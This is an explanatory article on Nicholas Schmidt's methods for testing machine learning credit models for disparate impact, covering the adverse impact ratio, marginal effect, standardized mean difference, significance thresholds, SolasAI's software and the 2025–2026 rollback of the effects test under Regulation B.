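# Nicholas Schmidt's methods for disparate impact testing of machine learning models

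## What disparate impact testing is and how Schmidt came to apply it to machine learning

Disparate impact testing uses statistics to check whether a rule that applies equally to everyone gives one group worse outcomes than another. The rule may be a written exam for job applicants, a minimum credit score, or a computer model that ranks loan applications. The tester compares a protected group, such as Black applicants or women, with a reference group, such as White applicants or men, and judges whether the gap is large enough to need a justification. The practice grew out of American employment law in the 1970s and then spread to lending. Nicholas Schmidt, a consultant in Philadelphia, applies it to machine learning models, which use past data to derive a rule for predicting an outcome.

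Schmidt earned an economics degree at George Mason University in 2001 and an MBA at the University of Chicago in 2011, according to a 2023 speaker biography from the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation. He is a partner at BLDS, which applies statistics and economics to legal and regulatory questions, and he leads its artificial intelligence practice. That consulting work led BLDS to set up SolasAI, a software company, and Schmidt became its technology chief. *SolasAI*, a profile of the company by the research group FinRegLab, lists many BLDS clients among its users. BLDS dates from 2011 and SolasAI from 2021, as both firms state in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit they joined over a change in lending rules. BLDS sells disparate impact analyses and SolasAI licenses software for them, so Schmidt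 has a commercial interest in the methods he recommends.

Schmidt has written about these methods mostly with co-authors. *How Data Scientists Help Regulators and Banks Ensure Fairness* (Schmidt, Siskin and Mansur, 2018), presented at a conference on algorithmic fairness, describes how Schmidt, BLDS founder Bernard Siskin and Mansur advised banks. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidt and Stephens, 2019), published in a consumer finance law journal, lays out the steps of a review. A 2020 paper with Navdeep Gill, Patrick Hall and Kim Montgomery applies the tests to simulated data and public mortgage records. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021), on which Schmidt is the last of six authors, is a short survey of the law for people who build credit models.

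The 2018 paper responded to banks' uncertainty about how to show that machine learning models complied with fair lending law. Nearly all the large lenders were moving towards machine learning, but guidance from regulators had not kept pace. One bank that worked with the authors had replaced logistic regression, a traditional statistical model, with gradient boosting machines, which add together many small decision trees. It gained about 20% in lift, a measure of how much better a model picks out the right customers than chance would. An analyst can read the weight of each variable directly from a simple regression, but in a boosted model the effect of one variable depends on the others. Regulators worried that some combination of seemingly neutral inputs might stand in for race or sex.

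The older tests suited this situation because they need only the model's outputs and the group membership of the people it scored. The same calculation therefore works on a regression, a boosted model or a human loan officer's decisions.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American courts distinguish two kinds of discrimination that can arise from a model. Disparate treatment occurs when a decision takes into account protected status or a close proxy for it. A credit model that includes a variable for sex is a clear example. Schmidt and colleagues give the subtler example of social media "likes", some combination of which could reveal the sex of certain customers almost perfectly. Disparate treatment does not require prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate, and Hall and colleagues describe it as always illegal in lending.

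Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule or model gives a protected group worse outcomes, whatever the intent. Schmidt and his co-authors illustrate it with the FICO score, the most familiar American credit score. For most loan products, Black and Hispanic applicants have lower FICO scores on average than White applicants. A lender whose model relies heavily on the score will therefore predict more defaults among them and offer them less credit, even if the model contains no information about race. Schmidt and his co-authors think this disparate impact is probably lawful, because FICO scores do predict default. The remaining question is whether another model would predict default equally well with a smaller gap between the groups.

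Disparate impact testing measures differences in outcomes between groups, such as approval rates. Machine learning researchers have more often compared errors, checking whether a model wrongly rejects good borrowers equally often in each group. The two approaches can conflict, because when the groups' true default rates differ, as they usually do, no realistic model can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once. Schmidt and Stephens take this result from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. A lender who chose among models by error rates alone might widen the gap in approvals, so Hall and colleagues call the traditional outcome measures the safer route. Their reason is legal and does not settle which definition is fairer. Regulators and courts have generally looked at differences in favourable outcomes, regardless of how often each group repays.

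### The three-step test

The legal test goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1971. Duke Power, an electricity company, required a high school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs, and these requirements shut out Black workers far more often than White ones. The Court rejected them because the company had not shown that they measured the ability to do the work. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) the Court added that a worker could still win, even against a valid test, by pointing to another that served the employer as well with less harm. Lawyers now apply the doctrine as a sequence in which the burden of proof shifts from one side to the other:

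1. The plaintiff identifies an adverse impact on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff proposes a less discriminatory alternative that reasonably achieves the same purpose.

In court, opposing sides argue these steps. In the reviews that Schmidt and Stephens describe, one team looks for a disparity as a plaintiff would, examines the justification as a defendant would, and then searches for an alternative as a plaintiff would. The lender learns of a problem before anyone sues over it, but the review lacks an adversary with a reason to dispute whether a gap is small or a justification is sound. The reviewer has to settle those questions by their own standards, so the thresholds that Schmidt adopts matter a great deal.

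### How a review proceeds

The review usually starts when the model is complete but not yet in use. The model's builders have worked without data on race, ethnicity or sex. The tester receives those data only for the assessment and compares the model's outcomes across groups, using the adverse impact ratio or another measure defined in the next section.

If the tester finds a material difference, the review turns to business need. Banks already have staff who check that every model predicts what it should, and Schmidt and Stephens write that the model as a whole nearly always passes this step. They still insist on examining each variable and would remove any that lacks a sufficient justification of its own.

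Their discussion of email addresses shows what that examination involves. Tobias Berg and colleagues, studying a German online retailer, found that customers whose email address contained their name were 30% less likely to default. The variable predicts well, but an applicant could open a new account in a few minutes and look like a better risk without being one. Schmidt and Stephens also suggest, as a guess, that the variable works because many people with such addresses are using a company account, and so have a job. An employed applicant whose personal address omits their name would then be penalized, which asking directly about employment would avoid. American lenders must also explain rejections to applicants, but few people would infer anything about employment from being told that their name was missing from their email address.

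The tester does this before looking for another model with similar accuracy and a smaller disparity. Schmidt and Stephens expect machine learning to help with that search, since a complex model has more settings to adjust than a regression.

### When the lender does not know anyone's race

The tester's data on race are often estimates. Outside mortgage lending, as Hall and colleagues point out, American lenders may not collect information on an applicant's race or ethnicity. They do know names and addresses, and analysts use these to calculate a probability for each group. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, begins with census figures on the race of people who share a surname and then adjusts them for the neighbourhood:

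P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of the country's people of that race who live in the applicant's area. The symbol ∝ means the analyst rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose half the people with the applicant's surname are Black and half are White, and the applicant's area has three times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its White population. The products are then in a ratio of three to one, so the applicant's probabilities are 0.75 Black and 0.25 White.

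With weights, this person counts as three-quarters of a Black applicant and one-quarter of a White one, which preserves the uncertainty that labeling the person Black would discard. A group's approval rate is the sum of the approved applicants' weights for that group divided by the sum of all applicants' weights for that group. Suppose two applicants each have probabilities of 0.75 Black and 0.25 White, and a third has probabilities of 0.10 Black and 0.90 White. The lender approves the third applicant and one of the first two. The Black approval rate is (0.75 + 0.10) / (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.10), or 53%. The White rate is (0.25 + 0.90) / (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.90), or 82%.

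The weights give the right answer on average only if approval does not depend on race among people with the same surname and the same kind of neighbourhood. Where Black applicants are approved less often than White neighbours who share their surname, the method counts some of the White approvals toward the Black group and understates the gap.

### The law in late 2026

For most of Schmidt's career, federal law gave lenders a direct reason to run these tests. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids discrimination in credit, and Regulation B, which implements it, had stated since 1977 that Congress intended an "effects test" modeled on *Griggs* and *Albemarle*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit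 Opportunity Act Protections*). On November 13, 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed deleting the effects test, with comments due by December 15 (CFPB 2025). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed.

The bureau adopted its proposal unchanged. According to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress by its audit office, the rule was published on April 22, 2026 and took effect on July 21, 2026. Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which contains the new text, the effects test does not apply. A neutral criterion violates the Act only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intent to help or harm a protected group. The 2018 paper's account of disparate treatment is broader, since it requires only that a feature be essentially a proxy.

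The bureau's main argument is that the credit statute has no phrase referring to effects. The Supreme Court gave central importance to such a phrase, about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Opponents reply that the credit statute's wording, "on the basis of", also appears in *Griggs*, and that a 1976 Senate report named *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the credit statute, though a higher court later set aside one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed without deciding that the claims exist. The bureau considers these decisions weak support because none of the opinions analysed the text closely, but it concedes that courts have the final say on what the statute means.

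Other federal agencies have made similar changes. The Federal Trade Commission has ended its enforcement of disparate impact claims, Berry (2026) reported on August 7 in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

The bureau's rule, however, covers only one statute. Mortgage lenders are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, and employers are still subject to *Griggs* and the civil rights law it interpreted. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey also have strict anti-discrimination rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. Some lenders had asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own compliance. The bureau declined, saying that the subject was too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws. It also argued that the threat of disparate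 impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which may be unconstitutional.

That last argument bears directly on Schmidt's business. BLDS, SolasAI and two non-profit groups sued the bureau in Washington on May 27, 2026. In their joint complaint with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the firms deny that their analyses lead anyone to treat similar applicants differently. They say that clients have cut spending on their services and that SolasAI had to delay raising capital. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reports that the last written argument is due on January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers brought a second challenge in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending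 Protections*, Rouzer (2026) announced that suit for the lawyers involved. Until a court sets the rule aside, lenders operate under the revised Regulation B.

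## Three measures of disparity: adverse impact ratio, standardized mean difference and marginal effect

The right measure depends on what the model produces. If it produces a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, the tester can compare how often each group gets a yes. The adverse impact ratio (AIR) divides one group's rate by the other's, and the marginal effect (ME) subtracts one rate from the other. If the model produces a number, such as a probability of default or an interest rate, the standardized mean difference (SMD) compares the groups' averages.

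### The adverse impact ratio

AIR = protected group's rate of favourable outcomes / reference group's rate of favourable outcomes

In its software documentation, SolasAI (2023) gives the example of a lender that makes offers to 10% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants, for an AIR of 0.50. An AIR of 1 means equal rates, and lower values are worse for the protected group. The favourable outcome is the one the applicant wants, which may be the opposite of what the model predicts. For example, a model that predicts default gives its highest scores to the riskiest applicants, so the tester has to count low scores as favourable.

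The adverse impact ratio comes from employment law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978) compare the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. The term "adverse impact" came into wide use after the guidelines introduced it, according to *Adverse Impact Analysis*, a book on measuring employment disparities. Statisticians call the ratio the relative risk ratio.

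Some academics call the AIR itself "disparate impact". SolasAI points out that other measures can also show disparate impact in the legal sense, and that a low AIR can equally result from disparate treatment. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) similarly criticize researchers who reduce the legal doctrine to one AIR threshold.

A single AIR can mislead when it pools several different decisions. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants for a secured loan and 40% for an unsecured one, whatever their race. If a quarter of Black applicants and three-quarters of White applicants choose the secured loan, the overall approval rates are 50% and 70%, and the AIR is 0.71, even though neither product has a gap. SolasAI offers a segmented AIR, which keeps the approval rates within each product but reweights the White applicants to match the Black applicants'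 split between products. Both overall rates are then 50% and the AIR is 1. The adjustment would be a mistake if the lender's staff had steered Black customers towards the unsecured loan, because it would remove the disparity that the tester was looking for.

### The marginal effect

ME = 100 × (reference group's rate of favourable outcomes − protected group's rate of favourable outcomes)

With offer rates of 10% and 20%, the ME is 10 percentage points. Zero means equal rates, and a positive value means the protected group does worse. The ME comes from lending. Gill, Hall and colleagues (2020), in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, describe it as a measure the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau favours. Hall and colleagues cite the fall 2015 issue of the bureau's *Supervisory Highlights*, a periodical report on its examinations of lenders, as a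 source for the ME's use.

Statisticians also use "marginal effect" to mean the change in a regression's predicted outcome when one variable changes and the others stay the same. A regression of approvals on race, income and credit score might give a marginal effect of 2 percentage points for race, which compares Black and White applicants with the same income and score. The ME in Schmidt's papers compares all Black applicants with all White applicants, and on the same data it might be 12 percentage points. The two are equal when group membership is the only variable in the regression. Someone who confused them could mistake the whole 12-point gap for unequal treatment of equally qualified people.

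### When the ratio and the difference disagree

The AIR and the ME use the same two rates, and a simple identity connects them:

ME = reference group's rate (in percent) × (1 − AIR)

The ME for a given AIR shrinks as the favourable outcome becomes rarer. SolasAI gives the example of offers that reach 1% of Black applicants and 2.5% of White applicants. The AIR is 0.40, which looks severe, but the ME is only 1.5 points. In a marketing campaign with 10,000 people in each group, 100 Black people and 250 White people would receive the offer. A Black person is 60% less likely to get one, but matching the White rate would have changed the result for only 150 of the 10,000 Black people.

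If the lender instead approves 97.5% of Black applicants and 99% of White applicants, the ME is still 1.5 points, but the AIR is 0.98 and the disparity seems negligible. Yet Black applicants are two and a half times as likely to be denied (2.5% versus 1%). When nearly everyone is approved for a product, the ratio of approval rates is close to 1 even if the ratio of denial rates shows a large disparity.

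SolasAI also offers an odds ratio, which avoids this asymmetry. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the denial rate, and the odds ratio is the protected group's odds divided by the reference group's. The ratio is 0.39 whether the two groups' approval rates are 1% and 2.5% or 97.5% and 99%. However, few people have an intuitive sense of odds. Giving the two underlying rates alongside any of these measures is simpler, since readers can calculate the other measures from them.

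### The standardized mean difference

SMD = 100 × (protected group's average score − reference group's average score) / standard deviation of scores

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If credit scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, and Black applicants average 650 against 680 for White applicants, the SMD is −30, meaning the Black average is three-tenths of a standard deviation lower. Schmidt and colleagues suggest the SMD when the lender will use the model's output as a continuous variable. It can also measure gaps in pay or waiting time for a promotion.

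The SMD is better known as Cohen's d, after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who used it in his work on statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Testers later applied it to employment discrimination. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the units, so a tester can compare a gap in mortgage fees with a gap in interest rates. But a tester can't tell the size of the gap in dollars from the SMD alone. An SMD of 30 in fees could mean an extra $20 or $2,000, depending on how much fees vary.

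Anyone comparing published SMDs needs to check three conventions:

- **Scale.** The 2018 paper multiplies by 100 and the 2020 paper does not, so −30 in one is −0.30 in the other. The formula in SolasAI's documentation lacks the 100, but the worked example sets a threshold of 30.
- **Sign.** A negative SMD is bad for the protected group when high scores are favourable, as with a credit score. When low scores are favourable, as with an interest rate, a positive SMD is bad.
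- **Standard deviation.** Gill and colleagues list three common choices: the standard deviation of everyone scored, that of the two groups under comparison, or a weighted combination of the two groups' separate standard deviations. The first two include the gap between the groups as part of the spread, which makes a large disparity look somewhat smaller. For two groups of equal size whose averages lie one within-group standard deviation apart, the SMD is −100 with the combined figure and about −89 with the standard deviation of both groups together. At −30 the choice makes almost no difference.

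The SMD also depends on the scale used for the model's predictions. A lender can convert default probabilities into a points scale without changing the order of the applicants. The same people qualify at any approval rate, so the AIR and the ME stay the same. But the SMD can change, because the conversion may stretch one part of the scale more than another.

### How the cut-off changes the result

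Many models produce a score, which the lender turns into a decision by choosing a cut-off. The SMD measures disparity in the scores, while the AIR and the ME measure disparity in the resulting decisions. The same SMD can therefore occur with very different AIRs and MEs.

Suppose both groups' scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with equal spread and an SMD of −30. High scores are favourable. If the lender puts the cut-off at the reference group's average, it approves 50% of that group. The same cut-off lies 0.3 standard deviations above the protected group's average, and 38% of a normal distribution lies above that point. The AIR is 0.38 / 0.50, or 0.76, and the ME is 12 points. For any reference approval rate *r*, the protected group's rate is

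Φ(Φ⁻¹(*r*) − 0.3)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *z* standard deviations from its average, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. Three cut-offs give these results:

| Reference group approved | Protected group approved | AIR | ME | Protected denial rate / reference denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 0.93 | 6 points | 1.6 |
| 50% | 38% | 0.76 | 12 points | 1.2 |
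| 10% | 6% | 0.57 | 4 points | 1.05 |

The scores are identical in all three rows. The AIR falls as the lender becomes more selective, because the protected group has proportionally fewer people at higher scores. The ME is largest in the middle, where most applicants are close to the cut-off and a small shift moves many of them across it. The ratio of denials is worst when the lender approves almost everyone.

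A difference between two lenders' AIRs can thus reflect only how selective they are. A premium credit card and a mass-market card could use the same score and have AIRs of 0.57 and 0.93. Real scores rarely follow a bell curve exactly, so the figures will differ, but the AIR will still depend on the cut-off.

### Testing many cut-offs

Testers often have to assess a model before the lender has chosen a cut-off, or when they know the cut-off will change with the economy. Employers face a similar problem with hiring tests. Sackett, De Corte and Lievens note in *Decision Aids for Addressing the Validity-Adverse Impact Trade-Off* that employers usually calculate adverse impact after scoring the applicants. Some, however, run "what if" calculations while deciding where to set the passing score.

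SolasAI's software does this systematically with its AIR by quantile. The user lists the quantiles to test, for example every tenth of the population. The software finds the score at each quantile, uses it as a cut-off and calculates a separate AIR. In this example, the first AIR applies to a lender that accepts only the best-scoring 10%, the second to a lender that accepts the best-scoring 20%, and so on. At 100%, everyone gets the favourable outcome, so the AIR is 1. If many people share a score, several quantiles can have the same cut-off, and the software merges them by default.

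Another default setting treats low scores as favourable, which suits a model that predicts the risk that borrowers won't repay. With credit scores, high values are favourable, so a user who forgets to change the setting would measure each group's access to the offer as if the lender chose the worst applicants first.

SolasAI's worked example uses a decision-tree model that predicts mortgage interest rates, with ten cut-offs and an AIR threshold of 0.80. It tests outcomes for Black, Asian, Native American, Hispanic and female borrowers, and the sample output flags the Black, Hispanic and female groups. The software also has a simpler "scoring impact ratio", which counts everyone above the median score as having the favourable outcome. This gives one number without a business decision about the cut-off, but the median may be far from the cut-off the lender eventually chooses.

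Seeing the AIR at every cut-off may also tempt a lender to choose a cut-off just to pass the test. In the bell-curve example, a lender could raise its AIR from 0.76 to 0.93 by approving more people, without changing the model. This might really benefit Black applicants, or the lender might use that cut-off only for the test. Raghavan and Kim (2024) raise this concern about gaming more generally in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths" Rule*. Courts use such ratios to assess a practice's past effects, whereas developers use them as targets while building a model.

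### The 2020 mortgage experiment

Gill and colleagues calculated all three measures on a sample of 2018 mortgages from records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. These records include the borrower's race and sex, so the researchers did not need to estimate them. Everyone in the sample had already received a mortgage. The models predicted whether the loan was "high-priced", meaning that its annual percentage rate was at least 1.5 percentage points above an estimate for similar loans. The models used ten inputs, including income, property value, loan amount and the ratio of the borrower's debts to income, though a real lender would almost certainly use more.

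The team trained two models on 160,338 loans and tested them on another 39,662. Both were machine learning models with restrictions that make them easier to interpret:

- **A monotonic gradient boosting machine** is a boosted model in which some inputs can push the prediction in only one direction. A higher ratio of debt to income, for instance, could never lower the predicted chance of a high-priced loan.
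- **An explainable neural network** feeds weighted combinations of the inputs into small separate networks and adds up their results. An analyst can plot what each small network does.

The neural network predicted better than the boosted model. It ranked a randomly chosen high-priced loan above a randomly chosen ordinary one 87% of the time, compared with 81% for the boosted model.

For the AIR and the ME, the favourable outcome was a predicted probability of 0.20 or less that the loan was high-priced. The SMD used the predicted probabilities themselves, without the factor of 100. Since a high probability is bad for the borrower, a positive SMD means the protected group does worse.

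| Comparison (number of borrowers in the test data) | Model | AIR | ME | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (2,608) and White (28,361) | Boosted trees | 0.776 | 18.3 points | 0.628 |
| Black (2,608) and White (28,361) | Neural network | 0.743 | 21.4 points | 0.621 |
| Women (8,301) and men (13,166) | Boosted trees | 0.948 | 4.1 points | 0.084 |
| Women (8,301) and men (13,166) | Neural network | 0.955 | 3.6 points | 0.105 |

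The table does not give the underlying rates, but they can be calculated from the AIR and the ME. For the boosted model, the White rate of favourable outcomes is 18.3 / (1 − 0.776), or about 82%, and the Black rate is 0.776 times that, or about 63%. The model therefore predicted an elevated risk of a high-priced loan for 37% of Black borrowers and 18% of White borrowers. For the neural network, the figures are about 38% and 17%. The paper describes the neural network's result as Black borrowers receiving high-priced loans "21.4% more frequently", but 21.4 is the gap in percentage points, and the model put Black borrowers in the unfavourable category more than twice as often as White borrowers.

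Gill and colleagues write that the racial disparities would typically lead to further review of both models, while the gaps between women and men probably would not. All three measures support that conclusion, but they give different rankings of the models. By the AIR and the ME, the boosted model has the smaller racial gap and the neural network has the smaller gap between the sexes. The SMD reverses both rankings. The differences in SMD between the models are small (0.007 for race), so a tester should not give them much weight. Still, a lender choosing between these models on disparity alone would choose differently depending on whether it looked at the whole range of predictions or only at who fell on each side of 0.20.

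The effect of the cut-off is clearer in the same paper's simulated data. The team created artificial groups, treated high scores as favourable and set the cut-off at 0.6. For one protected group of 3,057 and a reference group of 16,943, the boosted model had an SMD of −0.206, about a third the size of the racial gap in the mortgage data. Yet its AIR was 0.752, slightly worse than the 0.776 for Black borrowers. The ME of 9.7 points implies favourable rates of about 29% for the protected group and 39% for the reference group, compared with 63% and 82% in the mortgage test. Because a smaller share of people got the favourable outcome, a much smaller difference in scores was enough to produce a lower ratio.

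## When a disparity counts: statistical significance, practical significance and thresholds

A gap between two groups may be due to chance in who applied, or it may be real but too small to matter. To test for statistical significance, the tester calculates a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if both groups were equally likely to get a favourable outcome. The tester usually calls the gap statistically significant if p is below 5%. A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to pass a threshold that someone has chosen.

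Schmidt and colleagues argue that a finding of discrimination needs both statistical and practical significance. With thousands or millions of records, they write, nearly any difference is statistically significant, including differences that barely change anyone's prospects. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023), a study of hiring models by researchers outside Schmidt's circle, relies on the AIR for the same reason.

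Suppose a lender approves 50% of 100,000 people in the reference group and 49% of 100,000 in the protected group. A common test divides the gap by its standard error, the amount by which chance typically moves it:

z = (*r* − *s*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*m*)]

Here *r* and *s* are the approval rates of the reference and protected groups, *n* and *m* are their sizes, and *p* is the approval rate for both groups combined. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 corresponds to a two-sided p-value under 5%. In this example z is about 4.5. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 tries, yet the AIR is 0.98.

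Now suppose each group has 20 people, and the lender approves 10 from the reference group and 7 from the protected group. The rates are 50% and 35%, and the AIR is 0.70, well below four-fifths. But z is only 0.96. If approval had nothing to do with group membership, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. With 200 people in each group and the same rates, z would be 3.0, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

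### SolasAI's decision rule

SolasAI's software puts the two ideas together under a single label, "practically significant". An AIR gets that label only if it meets each of these conditions:

1. **Statistical test.** The difference from equal rates is statistically significant, using Fisher's exact test for smaller data sets and a chi-squared test for larger ones.
2. **Metric threshold.** The AIR is below a value that the user sets, such as 0.80.
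3. **Minimum gap.** The difference between the two rates is larger than a number of percentage points that the user sets. Setting it to zero switches this condition off.

Fisher's exact test takes every possible split of the same number of approvals between the two groups and adds up the probabilities of the splits that are no more likely than the actual one. The chi-squared test approximates this well when the counts are large. Near the 5% significance threshold, the choice of test can change the result. Watkins and Chen cite a 2016 case against San Francisco in which one expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity, while the other used chi-squared and found one.

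For the SMD, the software uses a t-test, which compares the gap between the two average scores with its standard error. It then checks the SMD against the user's threshold. The SMD has no minimum-gap condition.

Because the label requires statistical significance, the software would not flag the AIR of 0.70 in the 20-person example. That protects a lender from acting on noise, but it also means that an unflagged result can reflect either a small gap or too little data. The amount of data needed depends heavily on how selective the lender is. By the z formula above, with two groups of equal size, an observed AIR becomes statistically significant at roughly these numbers of people per group:

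| Reference group approved | AIR of 0.80 | AIR of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 190 | 770 |
| 10% | 1,600 | 6,600 |
| 2% | 8,500 | 36,000 |

Even at these sizes, the test would miss a true disparity of that magnitude about half the time, because the observed ratio varies from sample to sample. A lender with a few hundred Native American applicants for a selective credit card could have a serious disparity that the test never flags. The tester should therefore look at the AIR and the p-value separately before treating an unflagged group as safe.

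The minimum gap does the opposite, removing flags from large data sets. In SolasAI's marketing example, the AIR is 0.40 but the gap is only 1.5 points, so with a minimum of 2 points the software does not flag the disparity. A lender should be careful with this setting because, if fewer than 2% of White customers receive an offer, the gap can't reach 2 points, and the software would not flag the campaign even if no Black customers received the offer.

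### Testing many segments

A company that tests each branch, product or job separately will get false alarms. If 100 branches treat everyone equally, about five will show a statistically significant gap by chance when tested at the 5% level. SolasAI's segmented AIR handles this with two tests on the whole set of segments.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test compares people only within the same segment, then combines the evidence to determine whether the two groups have equal odds of a favourable outcome in every segment. The Breslow–Day test checks whether the odds ratio is the same in every segment. If there is no evidence that it differs, the user can apply the combined result to each segment, and can therefore flag a small branch even when its own data would not support a flag.

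If the segments do differ, the software tests them individually and replaces the usual 5% cut-off with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th smallest of *m* with

(*k* / *m*) × *q*

where *q* is the share of false alarms that the user will tolerate, on average, among the flagged segments. The procedure finds the largest *k* that passes and flags that segment and every one ranked above it. Take four branches with p-values of 0.004, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. An ordinary 5% test flags three of them. With *q* at 5%, the cut-offs are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and only the first branch passes.

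The choice of *q* matters as much as the procedure. SolasAI's worked example sets *q* to 20% for three income segments, which gives cut-offs of 0.067, 0.133 and 0.20, all looser than the 5% rule they replace. That may suit a lender that prefers false alarms to missed problems, but a user who copied the example expecting a stricter test would be mistaken.

### Where the thresholds come from

Watkins and Chen trace the four-fifths rule to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official explanation of the number, but a later account from people involved describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the commission's staff could not realistically run one in every case, so a simple ratio came first. Some participants favoured 70% and others 90%, and they settled on 80%.

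A federal office that oversaw government contractors adopted the ratio in a 1974 memo as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Four federal agencies then put it in the Uniform Guidelines of 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) was facing up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. Employers could also use the rule to determine when they had to do the expensive work of proving a hiring test was valid, since the agencies did not ask for that proof if the test had no adverse impact.

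The guidelines never treated the four-fifths rule's 80% threshold as decisive. Raghavan and Kim explain that under the guidelines, a smaller disparity could count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if the sample was small. Schmidt's combination of the two kinds of significance therefore has a precedent in the guidelines. However, the guidelines compare each group with whichever group has the highest selection rate, while SolasAI's user specifies the reference group in advance. If Asian applicants have the highest approval rate, every other group's AIR will be higher when measured against White applicants than against Asian applicants.

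Schmidt and colleagues describe practical significance as a threshold that a court or regulator sets, but note that banking regulators had not said how they measured it. They therefore suggest thresholds of 0.80 or 0.90 for the AIR and −30 for the SMD. They do not derive these figures, but 0.80 matches the employment rule, and the magnitude of −30 falls between the values that Jacob Cohen called small (20) and medium (50).

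The AIR and SMD thresholds are not equivalent. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an SMD of −30 produces an AIR of 0.80 when the lender approves about 60% of the reference group and 0.90 when it approves about 84%. A more selective lender could therefore pass on the SMD and fail on the AIR.

SolasAI declines to recommend any threshold. Its documentation refers users to their compliance department, their lawyers or consultants such as BLDS. But its code examples use an AIR of 0.80 and an SMD of 30, and the example on its introductory page uses an AIR of 0.90, so a user who copies them uses the thresholds suggested in 2018.

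Neither the 2018 paper nor the software documentation gives a threshold for the ME. The closest equivalent is the optional minimum gap, which is the same measure as the ME, but the 2-point figure is only an illustration. In their 2020 paper, Schmidt, Gill, Hall and Montgomery also doubt that the 80% threshold is relevant to measures other than the AIR, as Watkins and Chen note.

The employment rule may soon lose its official backing. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice to the executive branch, told the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and leaves the statute unchanged. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January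 2027, to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Law360's undated *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was under review at the White House.

### The thresholds applied to the mortgage data

In the mortgage experiment, both models fail every threshold in the 2018 paper for Black borrowers. Both AIRs are below 0.80, and the SMDs, about 62 or 63 on the scale of 100, are about twice the limit of 30. The racial gap is also far too large to be explained by chance, with a z of about 22 for the boosted model.

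The comparison of women with men shows why a second criterion is useful. The boosted model's z is about 7, so a tester who looked only at statistical significance would report a disparity with near certainty. But its AIR is 0.948 and its SMD is about 8, and the neural network's figures are similar. Both models pass even the stricter AIR threshold of 0.90.

In the simulated data in *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models*, the boosted model and the neural network both fail on the AIR but pass on the SMD for one protected group. The boosted model has an AIR of 0.752 and an SMD of −20.6, and the neural network has 0.727 and −27.4. The tester has to decide which measure fits the way the lender will use the score. If the lender will apply the same cut-off as the researchers, the AIR is the better guide because it describes who gets the loan.

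### What the critics object to

Watkins and Chen argue that computer scientists have mistaken one screening device for a body of law. Six of the seven fairness tools they examined suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, extends it to error rates, so a model passes if one group's false positive rate is between 80% and 125% of the other's. Another, Audit-AI from the hiring company pymetrics, describes a ratio above 0.80 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC", but no such requirement exists. The Supreme Court said in 1988 that the 80% rule had been no more than a rule of thumb for courts, and in 2021 a federal court in Iowa held that satisfying it did not defeat a claim when other statistics showed a disparity. The federal fair lending regulations do not mention it.

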